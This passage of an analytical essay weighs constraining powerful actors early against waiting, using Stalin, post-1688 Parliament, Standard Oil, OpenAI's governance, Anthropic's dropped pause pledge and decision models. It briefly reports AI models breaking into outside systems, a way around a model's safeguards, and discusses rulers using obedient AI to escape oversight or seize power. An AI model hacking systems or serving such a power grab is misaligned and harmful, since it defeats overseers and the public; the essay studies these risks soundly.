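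### Allies who could have removed a ruler

In January 1923 the ailing Lenin advised the Communist Party to remove Joseph Stalin as general secretary. Party leaders considered the advice in May 1924, when they could still have removed him, but they kept him. In 1934 the party elected 139 members and candidates to its Central Committee. According to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 speech, Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of them.

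Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) explains how rulers escape the allies who could remove them. Those allies are a serious danger at first. In Svolik's data on dictators since 1946, about two thirds of those who lost power by unconstitutional means fell to coups, many times more than fell to popular uprisings. A ruler's allies can't go to court, so they can enforce an agreement to share power only by rebelling. But rebellion is risky, and they often can't tell whether a dismissal or a new security unit is a grab for power or ordinary government. They let doubtful cases pass, and each one they let pass makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed. Svolik uses "contested autocrat" for a ruler whom allies can still remove and "established autocrat" for one they can't.

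Suppose a ruler becomes safe from removal after three successful power grabs, and each carries a 30 percent chance that the allies notice and remove the ruler. The chance of getting through all three is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. If the allies meet regularly and share information, so that they catch 60 percent of grabs, that chance falls to about 6 percent. Svolik argues that councils and committees in authoritarian regimes help allies by making a ruler's behaviour easier to observe, but only while the allies could still win a fight.

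Stalin's rise is the closest historical parallel to the closing-window argument, because he passed a point after which his colleagues could no longer act against him. It is also discouraging for proposals to act early, since his colleagues had the power to stop him and a clear warning, but did not. Svolik finds that rulers become less likely to fall to a coup the longer they stay in office, which is consistent with a closing window. Selection could also explain part of this pattern, because rulers who survive ten years may have been stronger from the start.

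### Parliament and the Crown after 1688

England's Parliament bound a centuries-old monarchy early only in the sense that the new king was still weak. James II fled in December 1688. William of Orange needed Parliament to offer him the throne and then to fund a war against France. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from suspending laws, raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Parliament also granted the customs revenue for only four years at first, so William had to keep asking it for money.

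In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast look for the effects in lenders' willingness to trust the government. Earlier kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend or had defaulted, as Charles II did when he suspended payments to bankers in 1672. They report that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million by 1720. Interest on long-term government loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. The government could borrow so much more at lower rates presumably because lenders had become convinced that it would repay them.

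Critics mainly dispute the timing. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the cost of British government debt stayed high and volatile for decades after the revolution and moved more with wars than with constitutional reforms. David Stasavage has argued that lenders trusted the government most when the Whigs, the party that represented many of them, controlled Parliament. If so, the rules of 1689 weren't enough to reassure lenders, who also wanted people they trusted to enforce them.

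The constraint lasted, even if its effect on interest rates is doubtful. No monarch since has successfully claimed a right to tax without Parliament, and none has vetoed a bill since 1708. North and Weingast emphasise that Parliament had already deposed two kings, which made the threat of deposing another credible. Meng, following the political scientist Gary Cox, asks why the Crown didn't revoke Parliament's new powers once it felt secure. Part of Cox's answer is that Parliament gained control over how the government spent tax revenue.

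The Crown also came to depend more on Parliament over time, because each war cost more than the last. The closing-window argument predicts the opposite for AI, with the principal needing others less and less. The English case therefore shows that a constraint imposed in a moment of weakness can outlast that moment, though in this case conditions favoured the overseer.

Established actors can also weaken, which gives overseers another chance to bind them. The English crown was weaker under William in 1689 than it had been under James II in 1685. If the strength of AI companies and governments similarly rises and falls, overseers who miss one window may get another. The strong version of the argument is sound only if the strength of these companies and governments only rises.

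### Standard Oil

The United States restrained Standard Oil very late. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the company in Ohio in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, when the company was near its peak. Ohio's supreme court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the Standard Oil trust in 1892, but the owners reorganised and eventually put the business under a New Jersey holding company. In 1907 a federal judge fined a subsidiary $29 million, but an appeals court overturned the fine the next year.

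The federal government sued Standard Oil under the Sherman Act in 1906. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the company and gave it six months to comply. It split into 34 companies, and none of them rebuilt the monopoly.

The constraint on Standard Oil worked even though it was imposed 41 years after the company's founding. Standard Oil was rich, but it depended on the government for almost everything that made its wealth usable. Courts upheld its contracts, states granted its charters, and police protected refineries and pipelines that it couldn't move abroad. A rival claimant would have needed only a court order and a sheriff to enforce it to take the company's property. In terms of Mohseni's model, the company had most of the market but very little independence.

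Standard Oil was easier to constrain than it looks for two other reasons. It was already losing ground to new producers in Texas and elsewhere, and its share of refining had fallen to roughly two thirds by 1911. Its owners also lost little by obeying the breakup order. They received shares in every successor company, the shares rose, and Rockefeller became richer than before. The owners would have had much more reason to resist an order to hand the refineries to the state.

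The Standard Oil case counts against the simple claim that late constraints fail. It doesn't refute the strong version of the closing-window argument, because the company never came close to being too powerful for the state to enforce its laws against it. During the four decades of delay, competitors went bankrupt or sold out, and a late order couldn't bring them back. A government that waited as long to constrain a leading AI company might still win in court, provided the company still depended on the legal system.

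### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders tried to bind the company before it was powerful. They set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory without a product. In 2019, when it needed more money, they created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. On paper, the nonprofit was an unusually powerful overseer. Its directors owed their duty to the mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, not to investors.

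On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

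The board kept its legal right to dismiss Altman, but it no longer had an acceptable alternative to giving way. If it refused, the staff would continue the same work inside Microsoft, and the nonprofit would be left supervising an almost empty company. Threatening to let OpenAI collapse might have worked if the employees had had nowhere else to go, but Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees can also act as a check on a company's leaders, but here they used their leverage to defeat the board. They also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion.

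The early constraint failed because the board depended on the people it oversaw, and on a partner that had its own reasons to want them working. Meng's account of Guinea fits this case quite well, because the rule existed but the directors had no independent base of support from which to enforce it. The capability gap played no part, since OpenAI's models didn't help Altman outmanoeuvre anyone, as far as is known.

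In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control and become a large shareholder in a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public mission against profit. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the plan needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

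OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, obtained terms that require directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the corporation's board. The company must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes in its governance.

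The attorneys general obtained these terms when investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. The founders' board had failed to keep control of the company earlier, when it was worth a sixth as much. The attorneys general had independent power that the board lacked, because they didn't depend on OpenAI's staff and could go to court if the company ignored them. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because part of a large investment from SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year.

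But the attorneys general had this much authority only because of the founders' early decision to make OpenAI a charity, though the founders may not have intended this effect. If they had started an ordinary company, nobody could have demanded a say for the mission ten years later. The later terms are also weaker than the original ones, since the profit caps are gone and the foundation owns only about a quarter of the business. This fits the weak version of the closing-window argument.

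Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued in 2024 to hold it to the charitable mission he had funded, which he claimed it had abandoned. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case continued, and ruled in January 2026 that a jury should hear the case. Even before the trial, the suit revealed information that would otherwise have stayed private, including testimony by the former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before Altman's dismissal. Musk has a competing AI company, which makes him an awkward defender of the public interest, but rivals are often the only people with both a motive and enough money to sue.

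The new arrangement has yet to face its hardest test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. It also mentions a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began breaking into outside systems. A committee with the power to stop a release can use that power only if such warnings reach the committee.

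### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic bound itself without any outside overseer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording of that commitment. Anthropic was then a young company with little revenue, so a pause would have cost it far less than it would today.

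On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contains the commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from an automatic trigger to more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the old approach had meant tying the company "to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him up because he expected to change his mind, and the old approach was meant to bind the company for the same reason.

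Anthropic argued that a pause works only if others pause too. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its statement that if a careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also told reporters that competition had grown and that effective regulation was missing (Firstpost). The same week, it refused to drop its two restrictions on military use when the Pentagon threatened it. Anthropic therefore kept limits whose consequences it could bear alone and dropped one that would have let competitors overtake it.

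Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some of them now consider safety commitments by AI laboratories worthless. They see little reason to expect another company to keep such a promise if the one most associated with safety couldn't.

The competitive argument is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic had rivals and knew it might have rivals later. By the penalty test, the pledge was weak from the start, because Anthropic risked only its reputation by dropping it, while the gain from dropping it grew with the company's revenue. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, which made it hard to formally break. By May 26, 2026, the company had published eight versions, three of them in the eight weeks after the end of March.

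The policy had some effect outside the company. Other developers adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Companies can't repeal those laws by revising their own policies, so a self-imposed rule can outlast its author's commitment to it if a legislature copies it in time. The duty to stop training spread less easily than some other parts of the policy. SB 53, for example, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them.

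Anthropic has since slowed down without having promised to. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the company recently pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next one by six weeks. This counts in the company's favour, but a voluntary delay is not evidence that anyone could force it to accept a much longer one.

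### A "morally binding" accord

A state can still stop a company quickly when it wants to. In June 2026, after Amazon told officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the U.S. government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. It then imposed export controls so strict that the company took both models offline entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). This late constraint on one of the most capable AI companies worked, at least for a time. Researchers complained that the government was regulating by emergency intervention instead of through a clear process.

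Three months later, on September 29, the same government asked for very little in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up: internal monitoring of what models can do, a separate internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The companies also agreed that their models should not hack into other systems, after three of them had disclosed incidents in which models did something similar.

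The accord created no new legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

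An external auditor could make violations easier to detect, which most voluntary pledges don't do. But the accord has no penalty, and an auditor who finds a problem reports to a committee of the company's own board. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a board may struggle to confront a chief executive whom the staff want to keep.

Two months is too short to tell whether the companies have kept the accord. The government plainly had leverage over them, since it had just taken two models offline in days, but it chose a voluntary text because the president didn't want rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described the same reluctance in Congress two weeks earlier. The companies went unbound because their overseer was unwilling to bind them, just as Stalin's colleagues were unwilling to bind him in 1924. The closing-window argument has little bearing on such cases,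 except that willingness may come too late.

### Companies that ask for limits

On November 30, 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies, speaking within hours of each other, called for limits on AI. Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government would be able to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

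In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Altman and Brockman call for shared limits of the kind OpenAI's chief scientist suggested the same month. They describe these limits as necessary to keep people in charge, though they also want to continue building smarter AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation.

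One explanation is that they are frightened and can't stop alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that development has to slow down, but that he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is consistent with what Anthropic said in February. A company that believes a unilateral pause would only help its competitors has good reason to want a law that makes everyone wait. Such a law would also suit any contender unsure of winning, as contenders are behind the veil of ignorance. Employees' views give this explanation some support. VandeHei and Allen report that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

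Sacks has a less generous explanation: Amodei wants rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't. If compliance costs $100 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 20 percent for one with $500 million. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported similar fears in July, when Altman proposed an international body that would certify companies and use access to frontier models as leverage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

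The details of the proposals help to separate these motives. Audits and paperwork fit Sacks's explanation because they are fixed costs, but a compulsory wait between models fits it badly. A company that produced three new models a year would spend between half and three quarters of the year unable to build with its newest one, while a start-up that adapts other companies' models would hardly be affected. But if every company waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead, so even this rule isn't much of a sacrifice for it. OpenAI's limits are harder to judge because so much depends on where they are set. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as an elaborate way of setting no limits at all.

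Companies' actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their essays. Brockman signed OpenAI's appeal after funding the super PACs that favour light regulation, while Anthropic funded their rivals, which makes Anthropic's appeal more believable. A law could work whatever the companies' motives, since an exemption for start-ups could remove most of the unfair burden and a court would enforce the rest whether or not a company was sincere. The appeals are not binding, and Amodei's first call to slow down, published in September, had little effect even though Altman agreed with it within hours. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found that the calls had produced no new laws and no real enforcement.

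## The case for waiting

The lack of new AI laws isn't necessarily a failure. A legislature that regulates a technology it doesn't understand may restrain the wrong activity, and may then be unable to correct its mistake.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to prevent a technology's bad effects, people have to know what they are while they can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to justify it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his view that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

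Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now everyone can see the pollution, but change is slow and expensive.

Britain had regulated motor vehicles much earlier. The Locomotive Act of 1865, written for heavy steam engines, limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required someone to walk ahead with a red flag to warn people whose horses might be frightened, but it did nothing about smog. Parliament later relaxed the flag rule, and freed light vehicles from the old restrictions only in 1896.

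Early AI rules have become outdated quickly. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which are now among the law's main targets. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

The case for waiting relies on one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that early controllers are ignorant, while the closing-window argument relies on the other, that control gets harder. Collingridge mainly blamed this growing difficulty on entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the one that needs changing. Entrenchment makes later control costly and slow but not necessarily impossible, so it supports the weak version of the closing-window argument, that early constraints are easier to impose, more than the strong one.

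Ignorance is also less of a problem here than it was with cars. People have known for centuries what happens when one person commands all the soldiers, even if nobody can say which AI system a president might use to escape the courts. A legislature doesn't need to forecast the technology to require that several people agree before an army fires on a crowd. Forecasts matter much more for rules about training methods or computing power, and those are the rules that have become outdated.

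Collingridge himself didn't recommend waiting. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, choose options with low fixed costs and keep alternatives available. Croy objects that this flexibility is expensive, and that its cost is as hard to predict as everything else about a new technology. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring air pollution. Croy would settle for ensuring that at least some options under development are easy to correct.

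### Option value

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood has a 30 percent chance of being worth 25 and is otherwise worth nothing. The valley's average value is 7.5, so a planner who has to decide today should build the dam.

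But suppose that research will reveal the valley's true value within a year, and that a benefit next year is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today. The planner can then wait, and build only if the valley proves worthless. Waiting is worth

0.9 × (0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10) = 13.05,

which is more than 10. A planner who forgets that information is on its way will therefore be too quick to build. If the research revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the same point, that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance.

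Supporters and opponents of early AI rules can both use this reasoning, because they disagree about which decision would be hard to reverse. Supporters think it is letting a company or president become too powerful to restrain, while opponents think it is adopting the rule. A licensing system soon acquires inspectors, consultants and licensed companies that would all lose from its repeal, and a start-up that failed because of a mistaken rule won't come back when the legislature corrects it.

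Opponents' case is particularly strong against rules designed to hold after overseers have lost their leverage. The protections that keep a powerful principal from undoing such a rule will probably also make it hard for a well-meaning legislature to correct the rule's mistakes.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study a case closer to AI regulation, in which doing nothing causes the irreversible harm. An authority decides in each of three periods whether to control pollution, and learns more as time passes. They call a period critical if failing to act in it means that acting later would never be worthwhile, whatever the authority learned. In a critical period, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting at once, because only an authority that has acted can use the new information to change course.

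If the damage becomes irreversible only after a further delay, an authority that waits can still use some of what it learns, so the prospect of learning could favour either acting now or waiting. For AI, the choice depends on whether overseers will get another chance to decide before they lose their leverage. Congress will almost certainly get another chance with AI companies, but a court that lets a president replace the last human officers in a chain of command with AI may not.

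The case for waiting also depends on whether overseers would learn more by waiting or by acting. Fisher and Hanemann note that the case for control is weaker if the main uncertainty is about what happens without controls and leaving things alone would resolve it. Trying controls is more informative if the uncertainty is about their effects. Legislators are uncertain about both, which favours measures such as compulsory reporting that let them learn about unregulated AI and about how well a rule works.

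### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

The best-known economic model of waiting with AI is about waiting to adopt the technology, not waiting to regulate it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the sectors that adopted it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't switch back.

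Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one is reassuring. A planner who cares about total output, less damage, should let a sector switch when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output that the sector would gain now, where Qₒ and Qₙ are the qualities of the old and new technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. Here μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The square brackets contain what the sector would then lose permanently, where δ is the damage, ρ is the discount rate, and gₒ and gₙ are the two growth rates.

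Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's gross output. The discount rate is 4 percent and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formula then gives the following best pace of adoption, as long as no disaster has happened:

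| Years | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Sectors using a technology that improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology starts to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but takes longer to reach every sector, even though it is more useful than the slower one. This is because its potential damage also grows faster, while its benefits extend so far into the future that a short delay hardly reduces them. The result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

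In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the uses that harm society most can be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while high-damage ones wait until a fixed date. A president who wants to escape oversight is an extreme case of the wrong order, because escaping oversight is both the president's gain and everyone else's loss. By this reasoning, armies and police forces would be among the last to adopt the technology, well after accounting departments.

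This gives little support to those who want to postpone regulation. Someone has to keep the technology out of the dangerous sectors for decades, and the planner in the model never loses the power to do so. If real overseers will lose that power in ten years, the model supports slow adoption and gives them a reason to make rules early.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is limited by its assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. If people could learn only by using it, they would learn nothing by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that experiments in a few sectors might then be worthwhile. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse, and that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain.

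### A rule for deciding

Suppose a rule passed now is worth 0.6 to the overseers, because parts of it will miss their target, while a better-informed rule passed in a few years would be worth 1. Let q be the chance that the window is still open then. Waiting is worth q, so it beats acting now only if q is above 0.6.

If q is 0.4, acting now looks better than waiting, by 0.6 to 0.4. But suppose the overseers could take a measure that raises q to 0.8 and reduces the payoff by 0.1. Taking it and waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is more than either alternative. Such a measure is better than waiting alone if it raises q by more than it reduces the payoff, and better than acting now if the new q minus that reduction is above 0.6.

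Whether overseers should wait depends heavily on how long it will take them to learn what they want to know. If the window has an 80 percent chance of staying open each year, q is 0.64 after two years and 0.51 after three, so they should wait if they need two years but act now if they need three.

So far, the early rule can't be improved. Suppose instead that, if the window stays open, the overseers have a chance r of being able to replace the early rule with the better one. The early rule is then worth 0.6 + 0.4qr, and waiting wins only if

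q > 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.4r)

With r at one half, waiting is better only if q is above 0.75. If the overseers could certainly revise the rule, waiting would never be better, because they could have the early rule's protection first and the better rule later. The case for waiting is therefore strongest against rules that are hard to change, such as treaties and constitutional amendments, and quite weak against an ordinary statute that Congress can amend next year.

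The later rule may also be worth less than 1, since legislators could have more information but less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course. If haste reduced the later rule's value to 0.7, waiting would be better only if q were above about 0.86.

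Doubts about whether any rule would outlast the overseers' leverage mostly cancel out when comparing early and late rules. If each had a 50 percent chance of holding, both would lose half their value and the threshold for q would stay at 0.6. But the 0.1 subtracted for keeping the window open would not shrink, because the overseers bear it whether or not the rule holds. In the example, keeping the window open and acting later would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3, the same as acting now.

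### What it costs to keep the option open

Barnett's recommendations are measures of this third kind. They would let governments stop AI development later if they decided to, without stopping it now. Barnett wants governments to locate existing AI chips and to require new chips to securely verify their location in order to work. Governments would also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to keep manufacturing in a few places. Developers would have to report safety incidents, their stocks of hardware and their models' capabilities, and employees who reveal problems would be protected. The United States and China would begin exchanging information about their data centres and the capabilities of their models.

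Barnett says these measures would impose relatively small burdens today. That is plausible for reporting, because developers already collect most of the information. Diplomacy costs little money, but rivals that learn exactly who is ahead may become less willing to make a deal. Both measures also help overseers of every kind. A legislature, for example, needs to know what a company's models can do even if it never wants to stop their development.

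The chip measures have bigger drawbacks than they first appear to. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. Chips would be easier to track, but universities, start-ups and perhaps courts would depend on a handful of cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends nearly the opposite, with data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries and many parties keeping access to frontier AI. Barnett is worried about AI that nobody can contain, while MacAskill and Moorhouse are worried here about one group controlling it. A government that faces both dangers can't fully follow both recommendations. It could perhaps keep chips in large, visible data centres but divide those among several owners and countries.

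Governments could also misuse the controls. If a chip works only when it is verified to be in an approved place, whoever approves the places can switch off the computers of a newspaper or an opposition party. A president who was prepared to cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government over two contract terms might be tempted to use such a power. Suppose the decision rule includes a 10 percent chance that a government uses the tracking system to entrench itself, at a loss of 2. That adds 0.2 to the expected loss from the measure, and keeping the option open is then worth 0.5, less than acting now. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any shutdown would reduce the danger but also slow legitimate shutdowns.

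A legislature that waits and protects its options must still pass these measures while the window is open, and the companies will lobby against some of them just as they would against a stricter rule. The advantage of waiting is that a mistaken reporting rule does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

The easiest ways to keep open the window to constrain a company or a president with obedient AI may be safeguards against coups, such as several AI suppliers and human officers in key posts, and enough staff to run essential services if a government has to switch a system off. These measures have little to do with chips, and they preserve the overseers' leverage even if the overseers don't know what the next model will do.

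### If organisations set the pace

How long overseers can safely wait depends on how quickly AI changes the balance of power, which may happen much more slowly than the models improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this limits how fast AI transforms society. Two of them took a similar view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

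In medicine, for example, AI might speed up the discovery of drugs enormously, but drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Similar delays may apply to political power. A president who wants to automate the army needs budgets, contractors, bases and trained technicians, and a company that wants to make a government dependent on it has to win contracts from one agency after another.

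If this is right, q may be much higher than model progress suggests. Suppose slow organisations raise the window's chance of staying open each year from 80 to 95 percent. After three years, q is then 0.86 instead of 0.51. It stays above 0.6 for nine years, so the overseers could spend most of a decade learning before they passed a rule.

Two things make this less reassuring. First, the bottlenecks may slow overseers more than principals. Legislatures and courts are among the slowest organisations, while a company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for anyone else to reorganise. Second, people are trying to remove the bottlenecks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, recommends clearing away the bureaucracy that makes advanced AI hard to use in government. That would help regulators catch up, but also help a president who wanted to replace officials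 with obedient AI. Reformers could reduce the danger by speeding up AI adoption in courts, audit offices and legislatures first.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They think institutions need serious reform and that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Such reforms take years, so a later deadline mainly helps overseers who start them now.

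### AI as a later enforcer of agreements

A more speculative reason to wait is that advanced AI might solve the commitment problem. No institution can currently enforce agreements between the great powers, because none of these powers would trust an institution that had enough weapons to restrain them all.

An AI system might be easier to trust with those weapons than a human institution. In principle, its designers could give it fixed rules and strongly guarantee that it would follow them indefinitely. Rival governments' AI systems could inspect each other's internal workings, train a successor together or keep it in joint custody. Governments would need only enough confidence in these arrangements to prefer an agreement to war or to falling hopelessly behind. They might start with small agreements and extend them as trust grew, much as the American states and the members of the European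 Union gave some of their powers to a common authority.

A hidden flaw in the jointly trained system could favour one side, and the inspecting systems would need inspection too. One country might also gain a decisive advantage before the technology was ready. But if the system worked, it would supply the enforcer that the closing-window argument's fourth step lacks, and a late agreement might then hold better than an early one.

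Even with a perfect enforcer, the terms would reflect how much power each side had when they made the agreement. Suppose overseers could obtain terms worth 0.8 today, but these have only a 30 percent chance of lasting, so they are worth 0.24 on average. If the overseers' bargaining power fell by half while they waited for the enforcer, they would get 0.4 for certain, and waiting would be better. If it fell to an eighth of its present level, they would get only 0.1, and the enforcer would make that bad settlement permanent.

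Proponents of the idea accept this and describe an even worse possibility, in which AI systems are loyal to political leaders instead of their countries. A few leaders could then use an unbreakable agreement to divide the world among themselves and take everything from everyone else. Legislatures, courts and voters wouldn't be parties to the agreement, and a promise by the leaders now to include them later would have the same commitment problem. The prospect of AI enforcement may therefore be a good reason for two equally matched states to postpone their most difficult agreements, but for a legislature facing a president whose power is growing, it is a reason to get a share of control over the enforcing AI before anyone builds it.

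### Stopping AI and governing it

Some writers think that part of the window has already closed. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that the world can no longer stop AI's advance but can still govern its use. Even a limited pause would require each power to give up an advantage without being able to check that its rivals had done the same. Inspectors can examine a centrifuge, but AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and talent spread around the world. Amir notes that within a year of the United States restricting exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

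Barnett is more hopeful, because most AI computing power is still in relatively few data centres. The American government's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 can support either view. It suggests that a determined state can still stop a company on its own territory. But Amir points out that, according to Anthropic, other companies' models had the same vulnerability, so stopping one company didn't remove the danger. Nobody has shown that governments can act together to halt all developers.

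Instead of a pause, Amir proposes limits that each country would want to observe regardless of what its rivals did. One is that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, with enough time and information to decide. Another is a direct line between the major powers for use when an automated system raises an alarm. If such limits are self-enforcing, there is no deadline for adopting them, because they don't depend on anyone's leverage.

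A direct line probably serves both sides. A rule requiring human authorisation is less certain to do so. Amir also says that AI shortens decisions in a crisis from hours to minutes, and a general who expects to lose by waiting for a human may stop waiting. The rule certainly isn't self-enforcing inside a country, where a ruler planning a coup would want to be rid of it.

### Who writes the first rules

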